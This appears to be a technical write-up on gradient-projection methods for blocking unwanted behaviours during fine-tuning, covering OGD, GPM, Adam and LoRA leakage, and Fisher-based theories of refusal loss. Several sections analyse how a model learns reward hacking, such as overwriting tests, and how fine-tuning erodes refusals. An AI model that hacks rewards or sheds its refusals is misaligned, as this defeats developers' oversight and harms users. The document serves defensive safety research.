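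Skipping the step that makes the vectors orthogonal breaks the constraint. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) writes the same formula with the raw stored gradients in place of the vᵢ, which is correct only if those gradients are already orthogonal. For example, if the stored gradients are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) and the update is (1, 0), blocking both directions should reduce the update to zero. The formula with raw gradients instead gives (−0.36, −0.48), which moves the network backwards along both directions.

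Storing whole gradients also takes a lot of memory. For a model with 7.6 billion weights, 200 gradients at two bytes per entry take about 3 terabytes. *The Ideal Continual Learner* (2023) calls storing all the gradients prohibitive in deep learning. In practice, a developer has to reduce them to a few singular vectors or work on one weight matrix at a time.

*Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (Saha, Garg and Roy, 2021) uses less memory by storing the directions spanned by each layer's inputs. If a layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W, the gradient for one example is δxᵀ, where δ is the error signal from the layer above. Every row of that gradient is a multiple of x, so the span of the layer's inputs contains every direction in which an example can push a row of W.

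After each task, their method (GPM) passes about 100 examples through the network and collects each layer's inputs as the columns of a matrix. It keeps enough of the strongest singular vectors to account for most of the matrix's squared length, typically 95% to 99%. With these vectors as the columns of M, it replaces each later gradient G of a fully connected layer with

G − G M Mᵀ.

M stays frozen during a task and gains new columns when the task ends. In one experiment, GPM used about 400 times less memory than OGD.

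GPM's protection is also stronger in principle. If an old input x lies entirely within the span of M, any weight change ΔW that the constraint allows satisfies ΔW x = 0, however large it is. The first layer's output for an old example then stays the same, so the second layer receives the same input as before, and so on to the top. The network's answer to that example doesn't change no matter how far the weights move. This is only approximate when M covers 97% of the inputs instead of all of them, and it fails if other parameters are free to change. (The networks in these experiments had no bias terms and kept their normalisation parameters from the first task.)

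A developer could use GPM to freeze a model's answers to a set of harmful prompts. It is much less suited to preventing reward hacking, because the honest solution and the hack start from the same coding prompt. Freezing every layer's response to that prompt would stop the model from learning either.

Freezing the network's response to earlier inputs also leaves fewer directions for learning new tasks. After training on five dissimilar image datasets, GPM had blocked 78% of the gradient space. In *Continual Learning with Scaled Gradient Projection*, Saha and Roy (2023) relaxed the constraint by only partly blocking the weaker directions. This raised average accuracy on ten image tasks from 72.5% to 76.1%, though with about one point of forgetting.

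### Stored against recomputed gradients

Farajtabar and colleagues compared OGD's stored gradients with A-GEM's recomputed ones on three sequences of five digit-recognition tasks. The table gives the accuracy on the first task after training on all five.

| How the tasks differ | No protection | A-GEM (recomputed) | OGD (stored) | All tasks trained together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels shuffled differently | 60.6% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 93.2% |
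| Digits rotated further each time | 62.9% | 72.6% | 75.6% | 92.1% |
| Different digits in each task | 88.2% | 92.9% | 98.6% | 99.6% |

OGD's stored gradients did better in two cases out of three, but this comparison doesn't isolate whether stored gradients become inaccurate as training continues. The methods also differ in how much they remove from the update. A-GEM removes one averaged direction, and only when the update conflicts with it, while OGD always removes hundreds. Farajtabar and colleagues also chose a learning rate small enough for OGD to work well. At larger rates OGD sometimes did worse than A-GEM, as one would expect if larger steps made the stored gradients inaccurate.

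Saha and colleagues ran a longer comparison on ten shuffled-pixel tasks. The BWT was −0.14 for OGD, −0.14 for A-GEM, −0.15 for GEM and −0.03 for GPM. GEM did no better than OGD, even though GEM recomputed a gradient for every old task and OGD used stored ones. On 20 photograph-classification tasks, the BWT was −0.12 for A-GEM and 0.00 for GPM.

GPM, the method with the least forgetting in this group, used frozen directions. But its advantage may exist because freezing a layer's response to an input works however far the weights move, and a behaviour gradient has no equivalent. A clean test would start with the same directions and compare storing them with recomputing them during training. Sun and colleagues' experiment with different refresh intervals comes closer to that than anything here.

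### When stored gradients protect exactly

OGD needs the gradient of the old outputs at the current weights w, but it only has the gradient at w\*. Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama (2020), in *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent*, proved that this doesn't matter in the neural tangent kernel regime. This is an idealised description of very wide networks, in which training moves the weights so little that the output is a linear function of them:

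f(x; w) = f(x; w\*) + ∇f(x; w\*) · (w − w\*).

A linear function has the same gradient everywhere, so a stored gradient remains correct as w changes. If every update is orthogonal to ∇f(x; w\*), so is their sum, w − w\*. The last term is then zero, so the output on x never changes, regardless of the number and size of the steps.

The guarantee applies to examples whose gradients lie in the stored subspace. *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix* (2020) states the result for infinite memory, where the method can store a gradient for every old example. With 200 stored gradients, the other examples have only partial protection, even in a perfectly linear network. Similarly, a developer who keeps ten singular vectors of the behaviour gradients gets only partial protection for examples whose gradients lie partly outside the span of those vectors.

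Real networks aren't linear in their weights, so curvature causes an error in the old outputs even after projection. A model that has moved ten times as far can have about a hundred times the error. Bennani and colleagues also examined where their framework fails in practice, and stress how much the tangent kernel (the table of dot products between different examples' gradients) changes during training.

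This theory implies that a fixed constraint works for as long as the relevant gradients stay nearly constant, but it doesn't give a safe number of steps. How long the gradients stay nearly constant depends on how far the weights move as well as on the number of updates, so a thousand steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ may be safer than fifty at 10⁻⁴.

### Zero displacement under plain gradient descent

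Whether the directions are still the right ones is a separate question from whether the code actually blocks them. The second question has an exact answer for plain gradient descent. Each step is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η(gₜ − U Uᵀgₜ),

where θ is the vector of all weights and η is the learning rate. Multiply both sides by Uᵀ. Since the columns of U are orthonormal, UᵀU is the identity matrix, and

Uᵀθₜ₊₁ = Uᵀθₜ − η(Uᵀgₜ − Uᵀgₜ) = Uᵀθₜ.

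The weights therefore never move along any blocked direction, and Uᵀ(θₜ − θ₀) is zero at every step. This holds for any loss, any learning rate and any length of training. It still holds if the whole gradient is shrunk to a maximum length, a common way to keep training stable, but limiting each entry separately can break it.

The developer can check that the constraint holds during training by logging the norm ‖Uᵀ(θₜ − θ₀)‖, preferably as a share of the total distance ‖θₜ − θ₀‖. It should stay at zero apart from rounding errors, and steady growth means that something after the projection is moving the weights along the blocked directions. If the constraint is refreshed, the developer has to replace θ₀ with the weights at the last refresh, because earlier movement along the new directions was allowed.

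The developer can't tell from a reading of zero whether there is leakage, because the reading would also be zero if they had blocked ten random directions, or if the behaviour gradient had turned away from U long ago and the model were learning to cheat freely.

### How Adam brings a removed component back

Most language models are trained with Adam or its variant AdamW rather than plain gradient descent. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient. It moves the weight by η · m/(√v + ε), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, so weights with small gradients move about as far as weights with large ones.

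Take two weights, a blocked direction u = (0.6, 0.8) and a proposed update (1, 3). The update's component along u is 0.6 + 2.4 = 3. Subtracting 3u = (1.8, 2.4) leaves (−0.8, 0.6), which is at right angles to u. On its first step Adam divides each entry by its own size, which gives (−1, 1). The component of this along u is −0.6 + 0.8 = 0.2, so the model moves along the blocked direction after all. (Without the projection, Adam's step would have been (1, 1), with a component of 1.4.)

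Chen and colleagues found that AdamW's rescaling put about 4% of the gradient's length back into the blocked subspace. If that part pointed the same way at every step, a thousand steps would move the model as far into the subspace as 40 full-length steps. If it pointed in random directions, most of it would cancel. The logged norm can be used to tell the two cases apart, because it grows in proportion to the number of steps in the first and much more slowly in the second.

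In one reinforcement learning experiment, the effect was large enough to stop the constraint from working. Saha and Roy trained an agent on a series of Atari games, for 10 million steps each. When they passed projected gradients to Adam, the agent forgot each old game as it learned the next, just like an agent with no constraint. When they instead gave Adam the ordinary gradient and projected the step it produced, the forgetting largely disappeared on a sequence of six games.

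Projecting last keeps the displacement at zero, but on its own it can make the model worse at the task it is training on. In the two-weight example, Adam turns the raw update (1, 3) into (1, 1), and removing the component along u leaves (0.16, −0.12). The dot product of this with (1, 3) is −0.2, so the step slightly increases the training loss. Farajtabar and colleagues proved that a projected gradient step never points in a direction that increases the loss under plain gradient descent, but that proof doesn't carry over to a projected Adam step.

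The developer can fix this by projecting twice, first the gradient before Adam and then Adam's step. In the example, (−0.8, 0.6) becomes (−1, 1) and then (−1.12, 0.84), which has no component along u and a dot product of +1.4 with the original update. More generally, if P is the projection and D is Adam's positive scaling of each weight, the step is PDPg, ignoring momentum. Its dot product with g is (Pg)ᵀD(Pg), which can't be negative.

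### Partial projection in language models

Many continual-learning methods remove only a fraction α of the gradient's component along each protected direction, so that new tasks can still partly use that direction. Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Failure Modes of Gradient Modification under Adam in Continual Learning*, show that Adam can cancel this kind of protection entirely. Suppose the protected direction is a single weight and the method halves its gradient from 2 to 1. Adam divides its average gradient m by √v, and both halve, so the step stays the same size.

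In their simplified analysis, the effective learning rate along the protected direction is 1/(1 − α) times the intended rate. For α = 0.5, the predicted factor is 2, and they measured 2.14. They correct this by computing m from the projected gradient and v from the raw one. In the example, m halves while √v stays the same, so the step is half as long, as intended.

They tested this on a language model with 256 million weights, trained in turn on eight kinds of text, including news, encyclopedia articles and medical abstracts. On their forgetting score, where lower is better, the model scored 12.6 with no protection, 11.0 when the projected gradient went into both averages and 9.1 with the remedy. OGD and GPM, run in the usual way, scored 10.9 and 10.7. GPM had almost eliminated forgetting in image networks under plain gradient descent, but here it removed only about 15%. Adam isn't the whole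 explanation, because each method could protect only four directions per group of weights. On a 7-billion-weight model with low-rank adapters and a different set of tasks, the corresponding scores were 21.9, 13.2 and 10.5.

The remedy failed when successive kinds of text shared many gradient directions. At a fixed strength it scored 14.1 (lower is better), compared with 13.2 for no protection and 12.5 and 12.8 for two ordinary projection methods. When Hu and colleagues made the strength fall automatically as more of the new gradient pointed into the protected subspace, the remedy worked again and scored 9.4.

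A developer blocking an unwanted behaviour shouldn't copy that last feature. It would weaken the constraint when training pushes hardest towards the behaviour, because that is when the gradient points most strongly into the blocked subspace. Computing v from the raw gradient isn't enough for a full block either. Adam still divides each weight's entry by a different number after the projection, so the finished step needs its own projection.

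### Momentum and weight decay

Adam's average m also carries old gradients forward. If the developer turns on the constraint mid-run, m still contains a component along U from earlier steps, and projecting new gradients doesn't remove it. With the usual setting, each step keeps 90% of the old average, so a leftover component of 3 contributes 2.7 to the next step, then 2.43, then 2.19, and so on, for a total of 27. With simple momentum, the model therefore moves another nine steps' worth along the blocked direction after the constraint is turned on.

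A constraint that starts at step 0 avoids this problem because the momentum m starts at zero. The problem returns each time the constraint is refreshed, because m was never projected against the new directions. Hu and colleagues show algebraically that projecting the gradient and projecting the momentum give the same result only if the old momentum has no component in the protected subspace. Replacing m with m − U Uᵀm whenever U changes fixes the problem, as does projecting every finished step. In the log, leftover momentum appears as a quick rise after U changes, with about 90% of the rise within 22 steps, followed by a plateau.

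Weight decay moves the weights without using the gradient at all. At each step AdamW multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ, where λ is the decay strength, so the component of the weights along a blocked direction u shrinks as

uᵀθₜ = (1 − ηλ)ᵗ uᵀθ₀.

With η = 10⁻⁴ and λ = 0.1, weight decay removes about 10% of the weights' component along u over 10,000 steps. A short fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps at η = 10⁻⁵ removes only 0.1%. This shrinkage can make the behaviour more or less likely, depending on the sign of uᵀθ₀. If the original model avoids a behaviour partly because its weights have a large negative component along u, weight decay slowly weakens that avoidance.

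The developer can recognise decay in the log because the formula predicts its size before training starts. One remedy is to switch decay off. Another is to shrink the weights towards θ₀ instead of towards zero: a constrained model's θₜ − θ₀ has no component along U, so shrinking it doesn't create one. A more general safeguard, which also covers Adam's scaling, leftover momentum and rounding, is to correct the weights themselves after every step:

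θ ← θ − U Uᵀ(θ − θ₀).

The correction resets the logged norm to zero, whatever caused it to grow. The developer should therefore log the norm just before the correction, because a value logged afterwards would be zero even if the rest of the code had a fault.

### Low-rank adapters

With a low-rank adapter, training changes only the two factors of the product BA. If G is the gradient for the full matrix, the gradient for B is GAᵀ and the gradient for A is BᵀG. LoRA normally starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so that the adapter has no effect at first. Because B is zero, the gradient for A is zero too. If a developer computes behaviour gradients for the adapter before training, the resulting directions involve only B and leave A unconstrained.

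A 2 × 2 matrix with a rank-1 adapter shows how the behaviour can get past the constraint. Suppose the behaviour gradient raises the top-left and bottom-right entries equally, and A starts at (1, 0) and B at (0, 0). The behaviour gradient for B is then proportional to (1, 0), so the constraint holds B's first entry at zero. Training then moves B to (0, 0.5) and A to (1, 0.4). Neither factor has moved along a blocked direction, so a log computed on the factors shows zero movement. But the bottom-right entry of BA is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the full matrix has moved by 0.14 along the behaviour gradient.

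The product BA isn't linear in A and B together, but freezing A at its starting value makes it linear in B. Blocking the directions in B then exactly blocks the corresponding directions in the full matrix. Freezing A also halves the number of trainable factors and may reduce performance somewhat.

Blocking an entire output direction v also works, and A can stay trainable, because keeping vᵀB at zero makes vᵀBA zero for every A. This is stricter than blocking one behaviour gradient, since the adapter can no longer change the output along v for any input. To block an input direction x, as GPM does, the developer has to remove x from the rows of A before training as well as project A's gradients. A doesn't start at zero, so projection alone only keeps Ax at its random starting value, and BAx grows as B grows.

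Whichever option the developer chooses, the logged norm has to be computed from the product BA, flattened into a vector and compared with directions computed for the full matrix. The correction after each step also has to be based on BA, because projecting B and A back separately would restore the factors but could still leave the full matrix displaced.

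## Why fixed directions stop matching the behaviour

Projecting every training step keeps the weights from moving along the blocked directions. The behaviour can still grow because the direction that increases it fastest depends on the current weights, which keep moving in the directions the constraint leaves open.

### The growth that the projection leaves

Let B(θ) measure how strongly a model with weights θ shows the behaviour, for example by the average log-probability it gives to a set of answers that overwrite the tests. If training has moved the weights from θ₀ to θ₀ + D, then

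B(θ₀ + D) ≈ B(θ₀) + b₀ · D + ½ DᵀHD,

where b₀ is the behaviour gradient at the start and H is the behaviour's curvature matrix. Each column of H holds the change in the behaviour gradient per unit increase in one weight.

If b₀ lies in the blocked subspace, the constraint removes the middle term and leaves ½DᵀHD. This remaining term grows with the square of the distance the model has moved, so a fixed constraint can look almost perfect early in a run and still fail later.

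The formula is approximate because H itself changes along the way. Störk (2026), in *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning*, gives a version that is exact for any twice-differentiable function. It replaces H with an average of the curvature along the straight line from θ₀ to the current weights,

H̄ = 2 ∫₀¹ (1 − s) H(θ₀ + sD) ds,

in which points near the start count for more. The difference can be large. In some of Störk's tests on deep networks, forgetting predicted from the starting curvature alone had a correlation of only about 0.4 with the forgetting that occurred.

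The same expansion shows how the behaviour gradient turns. At the new weights it is roughly b₀ + HD, and the part of HD outside the blocked subspace is what leaks. With a single blocked direction, a turn by an angle φ leaves an overlap of cos φ and a leakage of sin φ. The 37-degree turn in the earlier three-weight example gives an overlap of 0.8 and a leakage of 0.6, and even an overlap of 0.95 leaks 0.31. (Some papers report the squared overlap, which would be 0.64 in the first case.)

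How fast the behaviour grows depends on both the leakage and what else training pushes towards. If training pushes only along the behaviour gradient, a leakage of 0.6 lets the behaviour grow at 0.6² = 36% of its unblocked speed. If training also pushes towards something else, such as solving the problem honestly, the behaviour can grow faster or slower than that, depending on whether the extra push points along the leaked part of the gradient.

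### A worked example

The following is an invented illustration with two weights, x and y. The unwanted behaviour is

B = x + 0.05y²,

and the reward is B + y, where y is progress on the intended task. Training is gradient ascent from the origin in very small steps, so time t can be treated as continuous. At the origin the behaviour gradient is (1, 0), so the developer blocks x.

Without the block, x grows at a rate of 1. With or without it, y grows at a rate of 1 + 0.1y, which gives

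y(t) = 10(e^(0.1t) − 1).

With the block, B is 0.05y². Without the block, it is t + 0.05y².

| t | B without the block | B with the fixed block | Growth prevented | Angle turned | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.06 | 0.06 | 95% | 6° | 0.10 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 89% | 12° | 0.22 |
| 5 | 7.10 | 2.10 | 70% | 33° | 0.54 |
| 10 | 24.8 | 14.8 | 40% | 60° | 0.86 |

The displacement along x is zero in every row, so nothing in the log would look wrong. The behaviour gradient is (1, 0.1y), which has turned 45 degrees by y = 10. If the curvature were twice as large, this would happen at y = 5. How far the gradient turns therefore depends on how far the weights have moved compared with the ratio of the starting gradient to the curvature.

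Part of the growth in B would happen even if the behaviour were not rewarded. If the reward were y alone, y would reach 10 at t = 10 and B would reach 5, because progress on the task moves the model to a place where the behaviour is stronger. The block on x would make no difference, since x would not move even without it. The remaining 9.8 of the 14.8 comes from the reward on B, which makes y grow faster and faster.

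Suppose the developer refreshes the constraint once per time unit. If y has reached yₙ at a refresh, the constraint allows movement only along (−0.1yₙ, 1), the direction at right angles to the current behaviour gradient. When y rises by s, x falls by 0.1yₙs. This cancels most of the effect on B and leaves an increase of 0.05s². Since s never exceeds 1.052 here, ten intervals add at most about 0.56. The actual total at t = 10 is 0.38, compared with 14.8 for the fixed block.

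The refreshed run still makes good progress on the task, ending with y = 8.6, or 86% of what training on the task alone would have reached. But it does so by moving x to −3.3, which the fixed constraint forbids. A developer who kept the old direction and added each new one would have blocked both weights at the first refresh and stopped all learning.

Refreshing the directions continuously would hold B at zero. Störk proves a similar result for a network's outputs on an old task: if training takes infinitely small steps, always in directions that leave those outputs unchanged at the current weights, the loss on the old task stays constant however far the weights move. With a finite refresh interval, the second-order growth restarts from zero after each refresh.

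Curvature can also reduce the unwanted behaviour. With B = x − 0.05y², the behaviour gradient has turned by 32 degrees by t = 10 and more than half its length leaks, but B has fallen to −2. A developer who sees high leakage therefore still has to measure the behaviour.

A developer could also compute a second harmful gradient after a small harmful step and block the difference between the two. In this example, the harmful step changes only x, and the behaviour gradient doesn't depend on x, so the difference is zero and gives the developer nothing new to block. In general, this method measures how the gradient turns when the model moves in a direction that the constraint already forbids. Taking a small step on the intended task and recomputing the behaviour gradient there would be more useful. In the two-weight model this gives y, which the developer can't block without also blocking the task.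 In a model with billions of weights, the new direction might overlap less with what the task needs.

### How training can bend towards sensitive directions

Preserving refusals is a slightly different problem because the behaviour gradient starts at zero. A small update Δ then causes damage of about ½ΔᵀFΔ, where F is the Fisher information matrix. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Batra, Karuturi and colleagues use this formula to define the region of acceptable updates as an ellipsoid that is narrow along sensitive directions and wide along the others.

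In February 2026, Springer and colleagues used the same matrix to explain why fine-tuning on harmless data can damage refusals. Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss, θ\* the weights of the safe model, and M the subspace spanned by the d eigenvectors of F with the largest eigenvalues. Let P be the projection onto M. Their Alignment Instability Condition has three parts, all evaluated at θ\*:

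- Low-rank sensitivity: each of the top d eigenvalues is at least λ, and all the others together add up to no more than a small number ε.
- Initial orthogonality: ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε, so the first fine-tuning step barely enters M.
- Curvature coupling: ‖F^(1/2) P ∇g g‖ ≥ γ for some positive γ.

The matrix ∇g holds the second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss, and the product ∇g g gives the change in the gradient as training follows it downhill. Under gradient descent with very small steps,

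θ(t) − θ\* = −t g + ½t² ∇g g + O(t³).

The first term is the model's initial velocity and the second is its acceleration. A path that starts at right angles to M can still curve into it, and under the third part of the condition it does.

From this, Springer and colleagues prove a lower bound on the drift, which (leaving out a constant in front of ε) is

‖F^(1/2) P(θ(t) − θ\*)‖ ≥ ½γt² − εt − O(t³).

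The damage is roughly half the square of the left-hand side. If ε is negligible, this is about γ²t⁴/8, so doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16. For data whose gradient points into M from the start, the displacement grows in proportion to t and the damage in proportion to t², so doubling the training time multiplies the damage by only 4.

Springer and colleagues suggest that this quartic law explains why refusals seem to collapse suddenly, since damage that grows with the fourth power of time stays invisible for a while and then rises steeply. But they also cite experiments in which refusals dropped sharply within five gradient steps. That early drop fits ordinary overlap with the sensitive directions at least as well, because t² grows faster than t⁴ at the beginning.

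### A gap in the quartic law

The step from drift to damage doesn't work as written. The bound on damage has an error term proportional to the cube of the distance. Distance grows like t, so the error is of order t³, which for small t is larger than the t⁴ term it is supposed to correct.

A small counterexample shows that the gap matters. A model with two weights, y and z, outputs a random number from a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean m = z − ½y². It starts at the origin, where m = 0, and shifting the mean to m causes damage of ½m². At the origin, the damage is sensitive only to z, because a small change in y hardly moves m.

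If the fine-tuning loss is −y − yz, the first descent step moves only along y, and curvature then increases z, so that y ≈ t and z ≈ ½t². All three parts of the condition hold, with ε = 0 and γ = 1, and the quartic law predicts damage of about t⁴/8. But the two contributions to m nearly cancel, so the true damage grows only as t⁸/128. At t = 1, the true damage is 0.011, compared with the predicted 0.125.

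During training, the model's path bends into the direction that was sensitive at the start. But the sensitive direction also turns, and to leading order the model keeps moving at right angles to the current one. The law therefore needs an extra condition on how fast the sensitive directions turn.

An appendix to the paper accounts for turning by subtracting a term ρt² from the drift, where ρ depends on how quickly F changes. It requires γ to be larger than ρ, which is not true in the counterexample. Because ρt² has the same power of t as the drift, turning can cancel the drift entirely, although Springer and colleagues describe turning as introducing only constant-factor and lower-order corrections.

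### What the experiments measured

A few large eigenvalues dominated Springer and colleagues' Fisher matrices, as the theory requires. *When Safety Routing Breaks* later measured this concentration in a model that had not yet had the study's safety training. For safety, the largest eigenvalue accounted for 49% of the total of the top 64, and the largest five for 66%. Sensitivity was less concentrated for a set of science questions, where the figures were 27% and 52%. Even for safety, a constraint that blocked the top five directions would have left out about a third of the measured sensitivity, whereas the theory assumes that the remainder is negligible.

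Springer and colleagues tested whether movement along sensitive directions is associated with harm. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, then scored the models' answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows the scores for some of their datasets.

| Training data | Qwen, all weights | Qwen, adapter | Llama, all weights | Llama, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
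| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| 100 school mathematics problems | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| 100 general instructions, selected for gradients like those of harmful data | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

When all the weights were trained, the overlap score, ΔᵀFΔ, was misleading for only one dataset, the specially selected instructions. Training on these instructions seriously damaged both models, but their overlap score was similar to that of the benign data.

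Springer and colleagues suggest that the score predicted harm poorly with adapters because adapters add strong new directions ("intruder dimensions") that shift the model's top eigenvectors, so a Fisher matrix computed before training no longer fits the model. If so, this is an example of fixed directions becoming outdated during training. They could have tested the idea by recomputing the matrix on the fine-tuned models, but they don't report doing so.

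None of these experiments tests the drift theorem itself. Measuring the curvature coupling required too much computation, and harmfulness was scored only at the end of training, so the scores can't be used to tell whether damage grew with the square of time or its fourth power. A high overlap score would also be expected if the first gradient already pointed into the sensitive subspace, as it presumably does for openly harmful answers. The results support the claim that movement in sensitive directions is associated with harm when all the weights are trained, but they don't show how the model came to move that way.

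### Why the theorem doesn't cover projected training

Springer and colleagues conclude that projecting updates away from sensitive directions gives only temporary protection, because curvature bends the path back. Their theorem, however, is about ordinary gradient descent, which merely begins at right angles to M. With a fixed constraint, the model instead follows

dθ/dt = −(I − P) g(θ),

and P(θ − θ\*) is zero at all times. Curvature still changes the gradient, but the constraint projects each new gradient and so removes the part that would have bent the path into M. The left-hand side of the drift bound stays at zero, and the mechanism in the theorem can't operate.

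This matters for published defences such as *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026), which computes a projection once, on the original aligned model, and applies it to every later update of the matrices it protects. The projection works like GPM's, with inputs taken from harmful prompts. The drift theorem implies nothing about how long this works. The projection can still fail if changes elsewhere in the network alter the inputs to the protected matrices. The method also adds a second constraint, on activations.

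The theorem applies more directly to a weaker precaution, which is to check before training that the data's gradient avoids the sensitive directions and then train without a constraint. *When Safety Routing Breaks* tried something close to this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two versions of it with extra safety training. It fine-tuned each model on the 100 harmless examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful data. The models' compliance with harmful requests rose from 0–6% to 53–55%, compared with 63–83% after fine-tuning on random examples. Another selection method led to 62–71% compliance, which for one model was higher than with random examples.

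Choosing data with low gradient conflict helped a little but fell far short of preserving refusals. This is consistent with second-order drift but doesn't establish it. Even the least similar examples in a dataset can have gradients that point partly into the sensitive subspace, and similarity to a harmful gradient doesn't measure overlap with the top Fisher eigenvectors.

Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Springer, later described the theory more narrowly. In the abstract listed for *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion*, they present the condition as identifying cases in which "static first-order protection can fail". This is easier to defend than the claim that projection inevitably fails, but the proof still concerns gradient descent without a projection.

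### How fast a fixed constraint can lose its grip

Even with a projection at every step, training can damage refusals, either because the developer left some sensitive directions unblocked from the start or because the sensitive directions rotate during training.

Suppose first that the blocked subspace contains every direction with a nonzero eigenvalue. Then ½DᵀFD is zero for any displacement the constraint allows. The cubic term in the damage must also be zero, because its sign flips when D becomes −D and damage can't be negative in either direction. The lowest-order term that can remain grows as the fourth power of the distance. In the bell-curve model, blocking z leaves m = −½y² and damage of y⁴/8.

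For reward hacking, the starting gradient isn't zero, and the behaviour can grow sooner. The table lists the lowest power of the distance with which each behaviour can change.

| | No constraint | Fixed block |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to hack the reward | distance | distance² |
| Losing refusals | distance² | distance⁴ if every sensitive direction is blocked, otherwise distance² |

Other things being equal, a fixed block should therefore work for longer on refusals than on reward hacking, so success at preserving refusals may overstate how well the method would stop a model from learning to reward hack. This advantage shrinks if the developer blocks only a few of the sensitive directions, because from the first training step the unblocked ones add damage in proportion to the square of the distance the model has moved.

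In the bell-curve model, a fixed block can also increase the damage. At t = 1, the damage is 0.125 with z blocked and 0.011 with no constraint, because the block prevents z from making up for the change in y.

Springer and colleagues' appendix contains a useful limit on the turning. If F changes by at most L per unit of distance, then

‖P(θ) − P(θ\*)‖ ≤ (2L/Λ) ‖θ − θ\*‖,

where Λ is the gap between the smallest eigenvalue inside the sensitive subspace and the largest one outside it. The left-hand side is the sine of the largest angle between the old and new subspaces. They use the bound to extend the drift theorem, but it equally limits how stale a fixed constraint can become. If 2L/Λ were 0.05, for example, a model that had moved four units would have a largest angle of at most 12 degrees. They don't report values of L or Λ for any real model.

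The gap Λ matters because eigenvectors with similar eigenvalues turn easily. If a sensitivity matrix has 1 and 0.98 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, changing both off-diagonal entries to 0.01 turns the top eigenvector by 22.5 degrees. With 1 and 0.1 on the diagonal, the same change turns it by only 0.6 degrees.

But a large angle can make the problem look worse than it is. If the developer has blocked the first weight in the 1-and-0.98 example, the sensitivity along the unblocked second weight is 0.98 both before and after the change. The constraint was weak from the start, and the turn did not weaken it further. To tell whether a constraint has become outdated, a developer should therefore measure both the angle and the sensitivity that remains in the unblocked directions.

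There is direct evidence that the Fisher matrix changes quickly in at least some layers. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, *When Safety Routing Breaks* found that the largest safety eigenvalue in one matrix of the final layer had risen by a factor of 11.2. For the science questions, the corresponding factor was 1.2. In the middle layers, the largest safety eigenvalues fell. (Safety training had earlier reduced them by a factor of about 100 in most layers, so even the increase in the last layer undid only part of that reduction.)

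These are changes in strength rather than direction. If the eigenvector stays the same, a fixed block removes movement along it whatever the eigenvalue, and a larger eigenvalue only makes it more important to have blocked the right direction. But the matrix changes so much over such a short run that a small L near the output seems unlikely.

The same experiments included low-rank adapters, which restrict updates without targeting safety. In the Llama model with the most safety training, fine-tuning an adapter on 100 harmless examples raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 11%, and 5,000 examples raised it to 31%. When all the weights were trained, compliance rose to 60% and 68%. The adapters' protection weakened with more data, which is consistent with damage building up as the weights move further from their starting point. But the adapters' own directions were also changing,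 and the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

Other work reports that the directions themselves move. *RefusalGuard* (2026) finds that refusal directions in a model's activations shift steadily during harmful fine-tuning. *SafeAnchor* (2026) updates its safety subspace after each new domain of training data because the earlier training may have changed which directions matter.

*A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) comes closer to testing a block on a single direction. It starts from the idea that later fine-tuning tends to pull a model back towards behaviour from its earlier, larger training phases, and uses the model's training history to define a "reversion" direction in its activations. The cosine between this direction and the model's drift rose from 0.43 after the first update to 0.65 by step 20. Unconstrained training therefore turned towards the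 reversion direction. This resembles the bending in Springer and colleagues' theory, though in activations rather than weights.

Blocking movement along the reversion direction reduced harmfulness after 100 steps from 19.0% to 8.5%, with little loss in task performance. The cosine at that point was −0.21, compared with 0.65 without the block, so the model was no longer drifting in that direction. The remaining harmfulness could have come from movement along other directions, or the model may have had some of it before fine-tuning.

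## Measuring how fast the directions turn

A fixed block works only while the behaviour gradient points roughly where it did at the start. Researchers have measured how fast several related sets of directions turn, and their results range from almost no movement to an almost entirely new subspace at every check. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how they measured turning.

### Angles between subspaces

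Two k-dimensional subspaces have k principal angles between them. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between directions at right angles to those already chosen. *Schubert varieties and distances between subspaces of different dimensions* (Ye and Lim, 2014) gives the standard way to compute them. If the columns of U and V are orthonormal bases for the two subspaces, the singular values of UᵀV are the cosines of the principal angles. Any distance between two subspaces of the same dimension that doesn't depend on the choice of axes must be a function of these k angles, so the measures in this literature all summarise them.

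Suppose a developer blocks the first two axes of a four-dimensional weight space, and after some training the behaviour gradients span (0.8, 0, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0, 0.8). UᵀV is then diagonal with entries 0.8 and 0.6, so the principal angles are about 37 and 53 degrees.

| Measure | Formula | Value here | Share of its maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace overlap | (1/k) Σ cos²θᵢ | 0.50 | 0.50 |
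| Chordal distance | √(Σ sin²θᵢ) | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Procrustes distance | √(2k − 2 Σ cos θᵢ) | 1.10 | 0.55 |

The table uses Ye and Lim's names, but some researchers call the Procrustes distance "chordal". *Learning Polynomials of Few Relevant Dimensions* (2020) proves that the squared chordal distance is always between 0.5 and 1 times the squared Procrustes distance. Even so, the same pair of subspaces is 71% of the maximum distance apart by one measure and 55% by the other.

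The overlap score is the most useful of the three here because it converts directly to leakage. In this example, directions in the new subspace leak between 0.6 and 0.8 of their length, with a root-mean-square leakage of √(1 − overlap) = 0.71. When each subspace is a single direction, the score is the squared cosine of the angle between them.

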